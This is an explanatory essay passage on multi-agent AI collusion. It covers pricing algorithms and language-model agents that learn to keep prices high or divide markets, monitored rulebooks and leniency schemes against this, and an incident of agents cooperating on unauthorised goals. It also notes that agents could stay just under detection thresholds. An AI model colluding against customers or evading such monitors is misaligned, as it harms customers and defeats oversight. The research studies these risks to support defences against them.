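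Good values don't remove the need for incentives either. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality example, two agents with nearly identical goals undercut each other until both chose the worst quality. In the running payoffs, suppose an agent cares about its partner enough to value each of the partner's points at w points of its own. If it exploits a cooperator, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, so it refrains only if w is at least 2/3. But once w is above 1/4, it would cooperate even with a partner it knew would defect.

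Deterring an agent that cares less than this still takes a smaller deposit than deterring a purely selfish one. If w is 1/5, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1.4 points to the agent instead of 2, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection, a deposit of 14 points is enough instead of 20. The agent still defects against a known defector.

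## When cooperation harms outsiders

Sellers collude when they use the same arrangements to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Each seller would gain by undercutting the others, but all would earn less if everybody did, so a cartel solves a social dilemma for its members. They watch one another's prices, retaliate against cuts and later return to the high price.

Economists often study it in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, 1.92, their combined profit is as high as it can be. With demand scaled to at most 100 sales a round, the profits are:

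| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The grim trigger formula implies that the firms can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.39. Each round, the two firms together gain about 23 compared with what they would earn at the competitive price. Customers lose about 38, partly because they pay more and partly because they buy less.

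### Pricing programs that learned to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn from payoffs alone, into this market. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices and valued profit in the next round at 0.95 times profit in the current one. The programs had no prior information about the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

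The researchers measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the programs got 70% to 90% of the way. In the settings the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, they forced one program to undercut for a single round and then let it choose freely again. In sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program cut its price about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs had learned through trial and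 error to deter undercutting with temporary punishment. None of them used grim trigger, under which one random experiment would have set off a long price war.

### Strategy or poor exploration

Prices may stay high because programs explored too little to discover that undercutting pays, rather than because they learned to punish it. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, showed in simulations of battery operation that imperfect exploration could produce seemingly collusive decisions. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, which suggests that better algorithms might sometimes lower prices.

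Calvano and colleagues take the objection seriously. They cite a 2008 study in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than programs that could punish. Such programs can't have been retaliating.

Their own programs behaved differently. Without memory, they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the weight on the next round fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. It rose slightly at still lower weights, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning speed. In about half of the sessions, each program's final strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the payoff they could have had. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the level of that cut, which is consistent with punishment but not with a simple drift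 back to the old price.

These tests are good evidence that retaliation sustained the high prices in this market. They don't rule out poor exploration as the cause of high prices in other markets, and the best-reply calculation assumes the rival has finished learning. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether someone could exploit the programs while they are still learning. With typical settings, the programs took 850,000 rounds to finish learning, or 97 years at one price an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

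### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's price in the same market. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

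The researchers ran 21 games of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. One included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A merchant could easily choose that wording without intending to collude. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the risk either, since GPT-4 replied to a user that it would not help sellers collude.

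The agents' plans mentioned price wars in 239 sentences, 221 of which were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Fish and colleagues tested whether such plans affected prices by resetting the games to earlier rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

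The agents' retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round and by about 0.02 in total as the response faded. Retaliation on this scale would take away less than 3 of the 7 points that firm A gains by undercutting in the table above. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements and may understate the response to a large cut, but it suggests that the agents overestimated the risk of a price war. When the researchers gave the two agents different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Some of the high prices therefore look like mistakes that a rival can exploit.

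Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed prices, though it should have weakened collusion. Their plans even mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found in another experiment that agents learn to charge higher prices when they keep the same partner. A marketplace operator decides whether agents meet again, so it can influence collusion without access to the firms' algorithms.

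### A public rulebook for two firms

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to make, and they divided the products among themselves. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to prevent such collusion in the same setting.

Two firms can each make up to 100 units a round, split between products A and B. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each product sells for $100 minus $0.50 for every unit the two firms make of it. If each firm independently maximises its own profit, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and the price is $63.33. If they divide the market to maximise their joint profit, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price is then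 $70, and each earns $1,800 a round instead of $1,444.

The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the firms had no governance. In another, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. The last used a public rulebook, which a program enforced as follows:

1. **Monitoring.** The program looks for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar quantities, concentrated sales and specialised firms. Every round, a notice tells both firms where each of them stands.
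2. **Warning.** The first step costs the firm nothing but puts it under review until a stated round.
3. **Fines.** If the problem persists, the firm loses 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
4. **Suspension.** A firm that keeps coordinating can lose access to the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
5. **Return to good standing.** Warnings and suspensions expire. Two rounds of recovery in a row earn a credit, which the firm can spend to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product's sales.

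These graduated sanctions are steep enough to deter if the program applies them often. Each firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800. To deter firms, the program would have to apply the lowest fine in at least 57% of rounds, or the highest in at least 20%.

Each condition had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves or each other. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

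| | No governance | Written prohibition | Public rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The rulebook lowered the average rating in all six model combinations. The prohibition did not reliably improve ratings. It helped with Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini's rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

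Publishing the rules wasn't enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It rarely used the harshest penalty, suspension. It suspended firms 12 times and rejected 244 other requests because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Under the rulebook, firms also received notices with feedback on their performance and advice to diversify, while the written prohibition stayed the same every round. A condition with these notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

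A more serious problem is that the ratings measure market division, not harm to customers. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the earlier study often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That is severe collusion on their scale, yet the implied price is $57.50, below the $63.33 that independent firms would charge. If each firm instead made 30 units of each product, customers would pay the full monopoly price of $70 and both firms would earn more than they would independently, but the rating would be 0. The researchers' measure of success would miss this case, although the program's check for similar quantities might catch it.

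The profits raise the same doubt. Without governance, the two firms together earned $79,829 per run on average, an amount competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds, so the runs probably lasted at least that long. If so, the firms earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment shows that monitored sanctions can change behaviour that a written rule does not, but it doesn't establish that customers paid less.

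Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The researchers tested only two firms at a time, with no direct communication and no new competitors.

### Separating wanted cooperation from collusion

A designer can't identify collusion from the agents' actions alone. Fishing fleets that agree to catch less may save the stock, while sellers that agree to produce less may only raise the price. To tell such cases apart, the designer has to compare how outsiders fare under the agreement, now and later, with how they would fare if the agents acted independently. Fish buyers may pay more this year but still benefit if the agreement keeps the stock from collapsing.

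Cooperation can also harm outsiders other than customers. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents cooperated on goals that nobody had authorised.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They warn that sanctions against every kind of coordination would also discourage useful cooperation. For instance, a ban on sharing information could stop sellers from fixing prices, but it could also stop delivery agents from avoiding a blocked road.

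Public information that helps agents sustain desirable cooperation can also help them collude, as public prices do in Green and Porter's model. Sealed bids make it easier for a cartel member to undercut the others unnoticed. In a case against container shipping companies, the European Commission had the firms stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. A marketplace could similarly limit what rival sellers see of each other while giving detailed records to an auditor.

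The auditor also needs to look at outcomes. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, conclude from tests of nine language models that reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't enough to guard against collusion.

Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. When the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for AI agents that hand over evidence, with smaller reductions in penalties for those that report later.

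Leniency for the first colluder to report works by making colluders distrust each other. Suppose two colluding sellers each expect to gain 3 more points, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering them and fining each 10. If both keep quiet, each expects 2 points. If only one reports, it gets 0 and the other loses 10. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and loses 5 on average. Both keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but a seller does better to report if it thinks its partner has more than a 2/7 chance of reporting.

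A reward of 3 points for the first report would make reporting the better choice whatever the partner does. It would also encourage false reports, so the regulator should reward only evidence it can check. Two agents could even collude to collect the reward, unless the reporter must also give up its gains from the collusion.

**Who pays the penalty.** Idowu and colleagues note that emergent coordination is hard to trace to one agent. A penalised agent can also return under a new name, which is a problem for reputation too. It therefore makes sense to fine the company that uses the agent, which gives the company a reason to test agents before using them.

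Competition law doesn't fully cover this kind of collusion. Calvano and colleagues explain that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and their programs made none. Firms can still be liable if they agree to fix prices and use software to do so. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that blaming the model doesn't count as compliance. His remarks don't settle whether high prices are illegal when two programs arrive at them independently.
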